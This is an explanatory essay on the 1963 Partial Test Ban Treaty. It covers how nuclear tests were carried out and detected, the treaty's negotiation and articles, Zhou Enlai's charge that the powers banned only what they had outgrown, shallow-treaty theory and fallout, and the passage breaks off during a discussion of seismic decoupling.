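# The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty: did the leading nuclear powers ban only what they no longer needed, and could AI limits do the same?

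## How the 1963 treaty came about and what it banned

In the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but kept the right to test underground. China, then a year away from its first bomb, said the three powers had given up only what they no longer needed. China and France refused to sign. Was China's reading fair, and could international limits on artificial intelligence also restrict only methods that the leading developers no longer need?

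### Why states test bombs

The steps in a nuclear explosion must happen in the right order within about a millionth of a second. In the usual design, ordinary explosive crushes a core of uranium or plutonium until its atoms release neutrons faster than the neutrons can escape, causing a runaway chain reaction. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, uses that first explosion to set off a second stage in which light atoms fuse. This can raise the yield, the explosion's energy measured in equivalent tons of TNT, from kilotons (thousands of tons) to megatons (millions of tons).

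Time's *A History Of U.S. Testing* gives examples of what weapon designers wanted to know: how far they could shrink a weapon without losing power, how much of a scarce ingredient they could leave out, and whether a bomb would still work in a different shape. They could calculate much of this, but past designs had surprised them often enough that they could be sure only after a test explosion.

Most tests served new designs of this kind. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) reports that only a small fraction of the designs that American laboratories exploded were identical to warheads that entered the stockpile. Tests also checked reliability. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear Testing* cites an American Defense Department handbook that lists finding faults in weapons already in service, and checking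 the repairs, among the reasons for past tests.

Weapons-effects tests show what an explosion does to other things, such as missiles, radar, communications and bunkers. The first American test series after the war, in 1946, was of this kind. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), the navy gathered more than 90 vessels in the lagoon of Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and the military set off two bombs among them.

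### Air, water, space and rock

An atmospheric test needs no shaft or tunnel, and the explosion was simple to set up and easy to photograph. American crews dropped bombs from aircraft, hung them from balloons, placed them on towers and fired them from cannon. The tests were not always cheap, and the expense and trouble of working in the Pacific led President Truman to open a test site in Nevada in December 1950.

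Atmospheric testing also spread radioactive fallout. When a bomb goes off near the ground, the rising fireball sucks up soil, and radioactive vapour condenses on the particles. The heavy ones drop close by, and the light ones can drift for hundreds of kilometres before landing. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of the US Congress, one kiloton set off above ground releases about 10 million curies (a unit of radioactivity). By its figures, all the atmospheric tests in Nevada between 1951 and 1963 released about 12 billion curies, while the 30 underground tests that leaked before 1971 released a total of about 25 million, nearly 500 times less.

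Atmospheric tests are also hard to hide. The fireball brightens, dims and brightens again, and this double flash distinguishes it from lightning or a chemical explosion. Filters can catch the debris far downwind.

An underwater nuclear test may cost less than one in a drilled hole or a mine, according to Carrigan, Harben and colleagues in *CTBT Technical Issues Handbook*, a guide that the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory produced in the mid-1990s. It can also be held in international waters, so that nobody knows whose bomb it was. If the bomb explodes below about 500 feet, there may be no fireball visible to satellites and very little radioactivity at the surface, so the main evidence is underwater sound.

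An American high-altitude test named Teak produced a fireball and halo about 600 miles across, which people could see from Hawaii, 700 miles away. A burst above about 20 miles also produces an electromagnetic pulse that can disrupt communications and power grids over millions of square miles, so the military was interested in using these tests to study such effects. Farther out in space there is no air to light up, so detection depends on satellites with X-ray and gamma-ray sensors.

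Underground testing was relatively new. The United States fired its first underground test in July 1957, at the bottom of an open hole 499 feet deep, and made no serious effort to contain the debris. The first attempt at full containment, a 1.7-kiloton test named Rainier, followed that September and succeeded. It also showed that scientists could collect the measurements they wanted from an explosion inside a mountain.

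*Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, explains why the debris from an underground test stays down. The explosion vaporises the rock around it and creates a cavity full of steam and gas, which expands until its pressure roughly matches the weight of the rock above. The shock wave pushes the surrounding rock outward. The rock then springs back and locks around the cavity, much as the stones of an arch hold each other up, and this squeezes cracks shut before gas can escape through them.

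It works only if the bomb is deep enough. The engineers' first rule was a depth in feet of 300 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. In October 1958 they buried a test named Blanca at exactly that depth and it vented to the surface. By the 1980s the working rule was

depth in feet ≈ 400 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3),

with a minimum of 600 feet. For 150 kilotons that comes to about 2,100 feet. Because of the cube root, a bomb eight times as powerful needs a hole only twice as deep.

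Underground testing is slow and expensive. In the 1980s a vertical hole took six to eight weeks to drill, and the bomb and instruments lowered into it could weigh about 100 tons. Tests of a bomb's effects on equipment generally needed a tunnel, which could take a year to mine with three shifts a day. A bomb at the end of the tunnel sent a burst of radiation down a long pipe to the equipment being tested, and fast-closing doors sealed the pipe before the blast arrived. The test chambers could hold a full-size satellite in a vacuum.

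Observers outside a country detect an underground test as a tremor. Earthquakes also produce tremors, around 100,000 a year above magnitude 2, and Carrigan and colleagues show that the signals of earthquakes and explosions overlap below about magnitude 4. A tester can also muffle the explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, which cuts the seismic signal by a factor of up to 70. A foreign government could therefore be fairly confident of detecting an atmospheric test but much less confident of detecting a small underground one. Because of this difference, governments argued for years over on-site inspection, which would let foreign inspectors visit to find out whether a suspicious tremor had been a test or an earthquake.

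### From Castle Bravo to the moratorium

Fallout became a world issue in March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb named Castle Bravo at Bikini. The yield was 15 megatons, while its designers had expected 6 according to one official account and 8 according to another. The wind also carried the debris farther east than forecast, onto inhabited atolls of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of its crew came home with radiation sickness, and the radio operator died of hepatitis, probably caught from the many blood transfusions he needed. In a separate accident, radioactive rain from a Soviet hydrogen bomb fell on Japan.

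Negotiations began in 1955. That May, the Soviet Union proposed an end to testing as part of a broad disarmament plan it submitted to a five-nation United Nations subcommittee. President Eisenhower endorsed a test ban in 1957, but the Soviet government would not accept his conditions, which included international inspection. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met for two months and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect violations of a comprehensive ban, including underground tests.

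This led to a moratorium, but not a treaty. The Soviet Union had announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing if others did, and in August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October. The United States carried out 13 tests in a week at the end of October. After that, none of the three powers set off a full-scale nuclear explosion for nearly three years. Only their public statements bound them. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States no longer considered itself committed, and promised only to give notice before it tested again. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Talks on a permanent treaty stalled over inspection, then collapsed in May 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

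### The resumption and the road to Moscow

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961 with the most powerful series of tests anyone had carried out. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded that month by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would need no inspectors. The Soviet government rejected this and insisted on a comprehensive ban. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion. On 30 October, a Soviet aircraft dropped a bomb over Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, that yielded at least 50 megatons, more than three times as much as Castle Bravo. The United States resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962.

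Nuclear testing peaked in 1962. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, count 178 explosions that year by the four states that then had the bomb. In August, the American and British governments proposed two draft treaties in Geneva, a comprehensive one with inspections and a partial one that left out underground tests. The Soviet Union accepted neither. In the months after the Cuban missile crisis that October, the two sides narrowed their differences over inspection but did not resolve them.

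Kennedy tried to restart the test ban talks with a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to work towards a comprehensive treaty, and he pledged that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later praised the speech to the chief American negotiator, saying that no president since Roosevelt had made a better statement.

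On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer to admit a few inspectors and dropped the demand that a ban cover all tests. He would now accept a treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and in the oceans. This was close to what the Soviet government had refused in 1961 and 1962.

The Moscow talks were short. The negotiators' communiqué, *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (The American Presidency Project, 1963), gives the timetable. Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain arrived on 14 July. Khrushchev chaired the first meeting the next day, and Andrei Gromyko, his foreign minister, handled the rest. Khrushchev ruled out a comprehensive ban almost immediately by refusing to allow even one inspection. The negotiators then settled the wording of a partial ban, which Harriman, Hailsham and Gromyko initialled on 25 July.

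Gromyko signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August with the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Home. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, endorsed it grudgingly and with conditions. The Senate held extensive hearings, debated the treaty for almost three weeks and approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. It entered into force on 10 October 1963.

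### What the articles provide

The treaty is very short, with a preamble and five articles. The full text accompanies the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. In the preamble, the three governments commit to seeking an end to all nuclear test explosions "for all time" and say they want to stop the radioactive contamination of the environment.

Article I bans each party from carrying out nuclear weapon tests or "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, beyond it (including outer space), or under water, including in territorial waters and on the high seas. Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control. The words "any other" cover explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. According to a State Department history on Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the official reason for including these was that nobody could easily tell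 a peaceful explosion from a weapon test without further controls.

The treaty leaves underground testing off its list of banned environments but never expressly permits it. An explosion in "any other environment" is illegal if it causes radioactive debris to be present outside the borders of the state that carries it out, and the clause sets no minimum amount. This condition mattered in 1970, when an underground test in Nevada named Baneberry vented badly and monitors tracked its debris as far as the Canadian border. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, stopped testing for seven months while it rewrote its procedures.

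The last paragraph of Article I forbids parties to cause, encourage or take part in banned explosions by anyone else. A party therefore could not lawfully help a country outside the treaty test in the atmosphere.

The treaty does not limit the number or yield of underground tests, or the building or deployment of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons only in 1974, in a separate treaty. The 1963 treaty also creates no inspectorate or other system for checking compliance, so each party has to rely on its own instruments.

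**Article II** allows any party to propose an amendment. If a third of the parties ask for a conference to consider it, the three original governments must call one. To pass, an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (now Russia), so each of the three has a veto. In 1988 Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela proposed making the ban comprehensive by extending it to all environments. They gathered enough support for a conference, which met in January 1991, but the United States had made clear that it would block any amendment.

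Under Article III, any state may join at any time by depositing its papers with the original parties. The treaty needed only those three powers' ratifications to take effect, so no other state could delay it.

**Article IV** gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties three months' notice, but they don't have to agree that the events justify withdrawal. **Article V**, the last, makes the English and Russian texts equally authentic.

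### Who has joined

Dozens of governments signed the treaty within days of 5 August 1963. It now has 126 parties, counting Taiwan, and the most recent to join was Montenegro in 2006. Ten more states, including Algeria, Ethiopia and Portugal, signed but never ratified. Others ratified decades after signing. The UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* shows that Argentina signed in London on 9 August 1963 and ratified on 14 November 1986. Pakistan also signed in August 1963 and ratified in 1988.

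Six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons today are parties to the treaty: the United States, Russia, Britain, India, Israel and Pakistan. China, France and North Korea have never signed it. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

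## The view that the three powers banned what they had outgrown

Zhou Enlai, China's premier, summed up this view to a Kenyan delegation on 5 September 1963, a month after the treaty was signed. He said the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union no longer needed atmospheric tests because they already had the essential data. Under the treaty, he said, they could still test underground, make and stockpile bombs, use them, and pass weapons and data to their allies. He called the treaty a huge swindle. A Chinese party-history journal printed an excerpt from the talk in 1994, and Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Zhou Enlai’s Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963) gives the Chinese text with a translation.

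The Chinese words translated as "essential data" mean something closer to "the main data". Zhou didn't claim that the three powers had learned everything they could from open-air tests, and he described how the Americans would get the rest. He said they had already carried out three underground tests since 5 August, and that their deputy secretary of defence intended to move the forbidden tests underground as far as possible. He also said that Washington had offered France the data it would otherwise have had to test for.

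Zhou was arguing China's case, since China had its own bomb programme and was publicly denouncing the treaty. His talk documents the argument well but is poor evidence of what American or Soviet weapon designers still wanted to know.

### Critics in the West

Some people in the signing countries were suspicious too. The World Socialist Movement's *Behind the Test Ban Treaty*, a British article from September 1963, pointed out that British ministers had called the danger from fallout negligible for as long as they wanted to test, but now Lord Home was recommending the treaty to every parent because it stopped fallout. The danger had not changed. Ministers may have changed their position because they no longer needed the tests, or because voters had become more frightened.

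Someone could think atmospheric tests were militarily unnecessary and still welcome the treaty. The Harvard Crimson supported it in the summer of 1963, arguing in part that the tests poisoned the air without necessarily improving the tester's military position.

The journalist I. F. Stone made a much angrier case in The New York Review of Books (1970). Stone wrote that the arms race had "merely moved underground", where American laboratories learned to do almost everything scientists had once thought possible only in the atmosphere. An Atomic Energy Commission press officer told Stone that the United States had carried out 98 tests before the treaty and 210 in the seven years since.

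Those figures cover only the tests that the commission had announced. Its totals for the two superpowers before the treaty add up to 224. The National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958 alone, and more than 200 others by the superpowers in 1961 and 1962. So Stone's numbers can't show that American testing doubled after the treaty, but they are enough to support the argument because they show that the United States kept testing underground, often and for years.

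Solly Zuckerman, who had been Macmillan's chief scientific adviser, recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1989 that Macmillan thought a comprehensive ban worth the risk of a few evasions. But the weapon designers, the military chiefs and their friends in Congress opposed any treaty that would hold up new weapons. Zuckerman wrote that they "yielded all they were prepared to do" when they gave up atmospheric tests.

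This version can explain why the American and British governments proposed a comprehensive ban in 1962, which would be odd if they wanted to give up only what they no longer needed. If Zuckerman was right, a treaty depended on whether the people who could block it still needed atmospheric tests, whatever the president and the prime minister hoped for. Apart from Zuckerman's own recollection, though, the evidence is thin. It consists mainly of a 1959 diary entry in which Macmillan remarked that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission were keen to go on experimenting indefinitely. That suggests they wanted to keep testing in general, but it is weak evidence that the designers had lost interest in atmospheric tests.

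Alva Myrdal, who ran Sweden's disarmament policy and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, came to this view gradually. In *New Roads to Disarmament*, Myrdal (1967) still called the 1963 treaty the greatest disarmament success so far, and guessed that governments had signed it because it happened to be the measure closest to ready. But Myrdal also complained that tests were growing in frequency and yield, and noted that of four proposals then under discussion in Geneva, the nuclear powers were actively promoting only the one that required them to renounce nothing, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The other three were a comprehensive test ban, a halt to the production of bomb material and a freeze on missile systems.

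By 1976 Myrdal had concluded that the superpowers were acting in bad faith. According to Joseph Kruzel's review of her book of that year, *The Game of Disarmament*, she argued that they had conspired to adopt half-measures that gave an illusion of progress and kept the arms race going. Kruzel objected that the book left no room for real dilemmas and played down the contrast between Soviet secrecy and American candour. This is a fair objection to the charge of conspiracy, but the argument that the powers gave up little they needed doesn't depend on a conspiracy. Two governments that distrust each other could negotiate honestly and still find that they can both give up only what neither needs very much.

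### The argument in steps

Without the accusations, the argument looks like this:

1. By 1963 the leaders had learned most of what atmospheric tests could teach them.
2. Underground tests could supply much of what they still wanted to know.
3. Latecomers had neither the results of past atmospheric tests nor a working underground programme.
4. So the ban cost the leaders little and would cost latecomers a lot.

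Critics usually add that the three powers signed *because* they were giving up little. This claim about motives doesn't follow from the other four claims. A government that gives up little may still do so for an excellent reason, such as keeping radioactive strontium out of children's milk.

The step about latecomers also has a gap. The treaty bound only the states that joined it, so a latecomer that stayed out kept its legal freedom to test in the air. Staying out might still have drawbacks. Zhou complained that the powers would call countries warmongers if they refused to sign, and a country that stayed out could expect no help with its tests from the treaty's parties. But these drawbacks are not the same as losing the tests, and a determined government might accept them.

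### Three ways a ban can be cheap

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, testified to the Senate in favour of the treaty on 13 August 1963. The passages Stone quotes from the hearing contain examples of three quite different situations that "outgrown" could describe.

A test ban does little to restrict a country whose designers already know enough to develop a weapon without more tests. McNamara said that the United States could develop a warhead of 50 to 60 megatons for its B-52 bombers without further testing.

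A country also gives up little by signing a ban if it has a good substitute for what is banned. McNamara told the senators that the United States had warheads for shooting down incoming missiles, or could develop them through underground tests, and that these would very probably destroy Soviet warheads. The designers might still have questions, but they expected to answer them through underground tests, which the treaty allowed.

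A country may also give up something it never wanted. McNamara thought the Soviet Union could turn one of its huge test devices into a 100-megaton weapon. But American planners preferred smaller, more accurate bombs, so a treaty that kept them from testing a 100-megaton bomb of their own took away nothing they had planned to have.

McNamara was trying to win over sceptical senators and had every reason to play down the treaty's drawbacks. His testimony is useful here for telling the cases apart, but judging whether he was right about the weapons requires the military record.

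The differences matter because a ban that requires little sacrifice at first can require more later, for different reasons. A state that has finished its tests may need more of them when new questions arise, and the treaty had no end date. A substitute for the banned tests can turn out better or worse than the signer expected. Stone thought that American scientists had surprised themselves with what they could do underground, and if so, the ban looked like a bigger sacrifice in 1963 than it proved to be. A state that never wanted a weapon would lose little even if it were behind, as a latecomer with no interest in giant bombs would from a ban on testing them.

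Zhou argued both that the three powers had finished the atmospheric testing they needed and that they could test underground instead. They had carried out hundreds of atmospheric tests, so he could hardly have said that they had never wanted them.

### A measure of loss

A simple formula brings these cases together:

loss = what the state would still have learned by the banned method − what the substitute supplies + the substitute's extra cost

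All the terms need the same unit, which here is points of military value. The first term is small if a state has finished its work or never wanted the results. The second is nearly as large as the first if the state has a good substitute, and the third is small if that substitute is cheap.

The numbers below are invented:

| | Still to learn by the banned method | Supplied by the substitute | Extra cost | Loss |
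|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 8 | 1 | 10 − 8 + 1 = 3 |
| Latecomer | 60 | 20 | 10 | 60 − 20 + 10 = 50 |

The leader's generals in this example could sincerely complain about losing three points, but the latecomer loses more than sixteen times as much. The view that the powers had outgrown atmospheric testing therefore requires only that their loss was small. Evidence that the leaders still needed many atmospheric tests, or needed a few very badly, would refute it, but a document in which an American or Soviet designer regrets a cancelled test would not.

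These losses depend heavily on how well underground tests can replace atmospheric ones. If underground tests gave the leader 3 points instead of 8, its loss would be 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 points, most of the 10 it could have gained by testing in the air. The latecomer is more vulnerable to the extra cost of testing underground. If that cost were 25 points and the tests gave it only 20, it would do better not to test at all, and it would lose the full 60.

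The same arithmetic suggests why a leader might accept a partial ban but resist a comprehensive one. A comprehensive ban also removes the substitute, so the leader in the example would lose at least 10 points instead of 3.

The formula leaves out what a state gains from a treaty, so a state's signature is weak evidence that it gave up little. A government might accept a large loss if its rival loses more. McNamara made roughly this argument to the Senate, saying that the United States had much more experience of underground testing and that confining the Soviet Union to it would slow Soviet progress and prolong the American lead.

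That also makes it hard to treat the superpowers as equal leaders. The Atomic Energy Commission told Stone that only one of the 126 Soviet tests it counted before the treaty had been underground. The Soviet Union was a leader in atmospheric testing, where it had set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, but it was close to being a latecomer to underground testing. Testing underground was therefore probably a worse substitute for the Soviet Union than for the United States, and the ban a greater loss.

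### The theory of shallow treaties

The view fits a more general theory about which treaties states choose to sign. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded to scholars they call the managerial school. These scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that punishment matters little.

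Downs and his co-authors reply with an analogy about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals does any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may keep their treaties because they choose ones that are easy to keep.

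To allow for this, Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty can survive without punishment because states have little reason to cheat, but deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to lower them. A cut of 5 per cent holds if each side will answer cheating with two rounds of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts get deeper.

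They find many real treaties shallow. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at the existing level, but let the Soviet Union complete those it was already building. The second, in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. They also point out that most of the cuts in gases that damage the ozone layer came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required the cuts.

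Whether the 1963 treaty was shallow depends, by definition, on what the powers would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough stand-ins, the situation at the time of signing or the earlier trend, and for this treaty they lead to opposite conclusions. The treaty required a great deal of change from the trend up to the record year of 1962, but almost none from the situation in the summer of 1963, when neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962 and Kennedy had promised not to be the first to resume.

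The trend seems the better guide. The 1958 moratorium had collapsed, so a pause in testing between two rivals could not be counted on to last. But the record years came straight after that moratorium, and the laboratories may have been working through a backlog they would have cleared anyway.

The treaty's lack of formal penalties doesn't settle the question either, because in the model, retaliation by the other side works as well as a written penalty. Either superpower could withdraw, and the American Joint Chiefs supported the treaty only on condition that the United States keep the means to resume atmospheric tests promptly. A Soviet leader considering cheating had to expect American tests in reply. The three powers may have kept the treaty because they had little use for atmospheric tests, or because each expected the others to resume testing if it broke the ban.

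The main reply to the theory comes from the managerial school. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two of its leading members, held that governments treat a treaty as a joint undertaking and respond to a breach by consulting, arguing and persuading. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity or changed circumstances. If they are right, states can keep difficult promises without much threat of punishment, and a record of full compliance does not show that a treaty required little.

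Some later treaties support this reply. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and Zuckerman reports that the two sides destroyed 1,269 of them in its first year. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues accept that both treaties were deeper than the agreements of the 1970s, but argue that the Soviet political system behind the earlier arms build-up then disappeared, so the build-up is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This is plausible for the 1991 treaty, signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but less convincing for the 1987 treaty, signed four years before. These rivals could sometimes agree to give up things that mattered to them, so the general theory is some evidence that the 1963 treaty was shallow, but not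 proof.

### What would refute the view

The strongest evidence against this view would be plans from before the signing showing that designers in 1962 and 1963 wanted specific atmospheric tests, that each test answered a question about a weapon their country intended to build, and that they had considered underground tests and found them inadequate. Such plans would show that the leading powers still had a lot to learn from atmospheric testing and lacked a good substitute. General demands for testing are weaker evidence. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs called for an energetic test programme "in all environments", according to the National Security Archive, but military chiefs have little reason to volunteer that they could do without something.

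Plans from after 1963 are harder to interpret, because a ban can make people lose interest in what it forbids. Laboratories that are forbidden to test in the air will spend their money on shafts and tunnels and stop designing atmospheric tests. Better evidence would be a weapon that a laboratory abandoned, or that the armed forces deployed with serious doubts, because nobody could test it in the open. The number of underground tests proves much less than Stone supposed, since a country might carry out hundreds either because the method works well or because it learns so little from each one.

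The view could also be wrong about latecomers. If a new nuclear power could build a reliable arsenal affordably with underground tests alone, the ban would not have hindered latecomers much either. Zhou could then have been right about the leaders but wrong that the treaty held other countries back.

The claim about motives can be tested separately by asking whether the leaders would have accepted a treaty that made them give up much more. The comprehensive ban that Britain and the United States proposed in 1962 would have been such a treaty, but they attached inspections that Khrushchev was likely to refuse, so they may have risked little by offering it. Kennedy's private concessions are better evidence. The National Security Archive reports that he would consider six inspections a year, or even five, while Khrushchev had suggested two or three. The small gap suggests that Kennedy, at least,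 was willing to give up something the United States still used.

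## The view that they banned what was harmful and could be checked

Kennedy's government defended the treaty as a ban on tests that did harm and that each side could check for from its own territory. Atmospheric tests spread fallout around the world, and instruments in other countries could detect them. Underground tests usually kept their debris in the ground, and a small one could be mistaken for an earthquake. If the negotiators banned atmospheric tests and allowed underground ones for these reasons, it hardly matters whether their weapon designers still needed atmospheric tests.

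Some of the treaty's wording fits this explanation better than Zhou's. Article I also forbids an underground explosion if its debris crosses a border, which governments had little reason to accept if they only wanted to keep a convenient kind of test. The treaty also banned peaceful nuclear explosions, though the US Atomic Energy Commission hoped to use them for digging. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 17, among members of Committee of Principals*, the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was still promoting a canal through Panama and a harbour in northern Alaska in the spring of 1963. The Americans took a clause allowing such projects to Moscow and dropped it there. Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) reports from declassified cables that Khrushchev thought world opinion would not understand the clause.

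### Fallout in milk and bones

Two products of nuclear fission caused much of the worry. Strontium-90 behaves like calcium, so children who drink milk from cows that grazed where it fell build it into their bones, where half of it is still radioactive after about 29 years. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in eight days, but fresh milk can reach a child sooner than that. The body then concentrates the iodine in the thyroid, a gland in the neck.

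In 1958 a citizens' committee in St Louis began collecting children's baby teeth, which absorb strontium as they form and retain it. The first results, published in 1961, showed that children born in the mid-1950s had more strontium-90 in their teeth than those born at the start of the decade. The Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that atmospheric tests harmed health, but Burr and Montford note that questions about strontium in food had come up in its own internal studies.

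By the time British ministers recommended the treaty, the tests of 1961 and 1962 had increased the fallout danger they had once called negligible. In two months of 1961 the Soviet Union set off more megatons than all earlier tests combined, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a history of the negotiations. Very large explosions throw debris into the stratosphere, and it can take a year or more to come down. The Harvard Crimson reported in the summer of 1963 that the average litre of American milk had contained twice as much strontium-90 that May as in May 1962, though this was still below the official limit.

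The Federal Radiation Council, which advised the American government, estimated that the 1962 tests might cause up to 1,450 cases of bone cancer and leukaemia, and that 110 to 139 babies in the next generation would be born with gross defects. Among about 190 million Americans, 1,450 cases would be roughly one per 130,000 people. Some people could consider that individual risk trivial while others found the total unacceptable. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. This doesn't show that the council was wrong, because the later estimate covers different tests and counts deaths rather than cases.

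Kennedy himself gave different accounts of the harm from testing. When he announced the American atmospheric tests of 1962, he put their biological effects at about 1 per cent of those of natural radioactivity. In July 1963 he told Americans that such harm was "not a statistical issue" and that the loss of even one life should concern everyone. He may have been sincere both times, since a president can accept a small harm for military reasons and still be glad to end it. But his concern for health had not stopped him from testing in 1962.

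The treaty reduced the harm from fallout. The United Nations committee that tracks radiation exposure estimates that the average person's yearly dose from test fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts (natural sources give about 2.4) and has since fallen to about 0.005. France and China tested in the air after the treaty, but on a much smaller scale than the superpowers had in 1961 and 1962.

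### What the public wanted

Health was a secondary reason for Americans to want a test ban. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported a survey taken shortly before the Moscow talks, in which 73 per cent favoured an agreement and 17 per cent opposed it. Of the whole sample, 47 per cent approved without conditions. When giving their reasons, 16 per cent said they wanted to find a way to end tests, 11 per cent wanted to end the risk of atomic war, and only 10 per cent mentioned fallout. Respondents also overwhelmingly approved of Kennedy's decision to resume testing after the Soviet Union did, and only 4 per cent of the sample opposed it on health grounds.

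Foreign opinion may have mattered more. In May 1954, two months after the Castle Bravo test, Eisenhower told his advisers that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked in 1958 whether better weapons were worth the country's moral isolation. Fallout reached countries that had no part in the arms race, which gave their governments a grievance that underground tests did not. Concern about foreign opinion was still connected with harm, but it was about reputation as much as health.

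### How to detect a test from abroad

Scientists from both blocs studied four main methods of detection when they met in Geneva in 1958.

**Air sampling** detects debris from a nuclear explosion. Aircraft or ground stations draw air through filters, which chemists test for radioactive fission products. Some of these decay in days and others over years, so their proportions show roughly when the explosion took place. The method works only if the wind carries debris to a filter.

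**Acoustic** stations detect the pressure wave from an explosion in the air, which is too low for people to hear and can travel thousands of kilometres. Sensitive barometers record when the wave reaches each station, and the differences in arrival time show where it came from. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, American acoustic sensors identified the explosion almost at once, before other sensors had supplied anything useful. Analysts guessed that the yield was about 150 kilotons, but within days officials were using a figure of 100.

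**Electromagnetic** stations pick up the burst of radio waves that a nuclear explosion creates when its gamma rays knock electrons out of the surrounding air. Lightning produces radio bursts too, so analysts compare the signal with those from other instruments. By 1963 scientists could also detect high-altitude tests beyond the horizon by monitoring distant radio signals that reflect off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. A nuclear explosion changes that layer within about 100 microseconds, whereas a solar flare takes minutes to do so.

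**Seismic** stations record the tremors from underground tests.

The United States already had such a network around the Soviet Union. In 1958 James Lay sent the National Security Council a technical report on how well the network worked (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*). It could detect and identify explosions of 10 kilotons or more at or near the surface, or in the air up to 50,000 feet, with a reliability of 90 to 100 per cent. For 3-kiloton explosions, reliability fell to 30 per cent. The network was just as likely to detect a 10-kiloton explosion underground, but analysts could not identify it.

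### Why small tests looked like earthquakes

An underground explosion pushes the rock outward, so the first movement at every seismic station should be a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, and some stations feel a push first while others feel a pull. A single clear pull is therefore good evidence of an earthquake. But when a tremor is small, background noise from wind, waves and traffic hides this first movement, and the stations may record only pushes even if it was an earthquake. A depth of tens of kilometres also points to an earthquake, because nobody can drill a test shaft that deep, but many earthquakes are shallower.

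The Geneva scientists proposed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts on land, plus ten ships. They concluded that it could detect atmospheric tests of one kiloton or more and 90 per cent of underground tests of five kilotons or more. They left it unclear who would staff the posts and how to decide when a suspicious tremor needed an on-site inspection.

The American government began to doubt these figures almost immediately. The air force office that tracked foreign tests studied the tremors from a series of underground explosions in October 1958 and concluded that small tests would be much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. It also raised its estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests. When the Americans presented these findings at the negotiations in January 1959, the Soviet delegation refused to reopen the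 technical questions.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force, added the idea of muffling a test in a huge cavity. A panel that reviewed it thought a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, costing 2 to 4 million dollars, which sounded impractical but stood up in theory. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that a cavity might cut the signal by a factor of 200:

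100 kilotons ÷ 200 = 0.5 kilotons.

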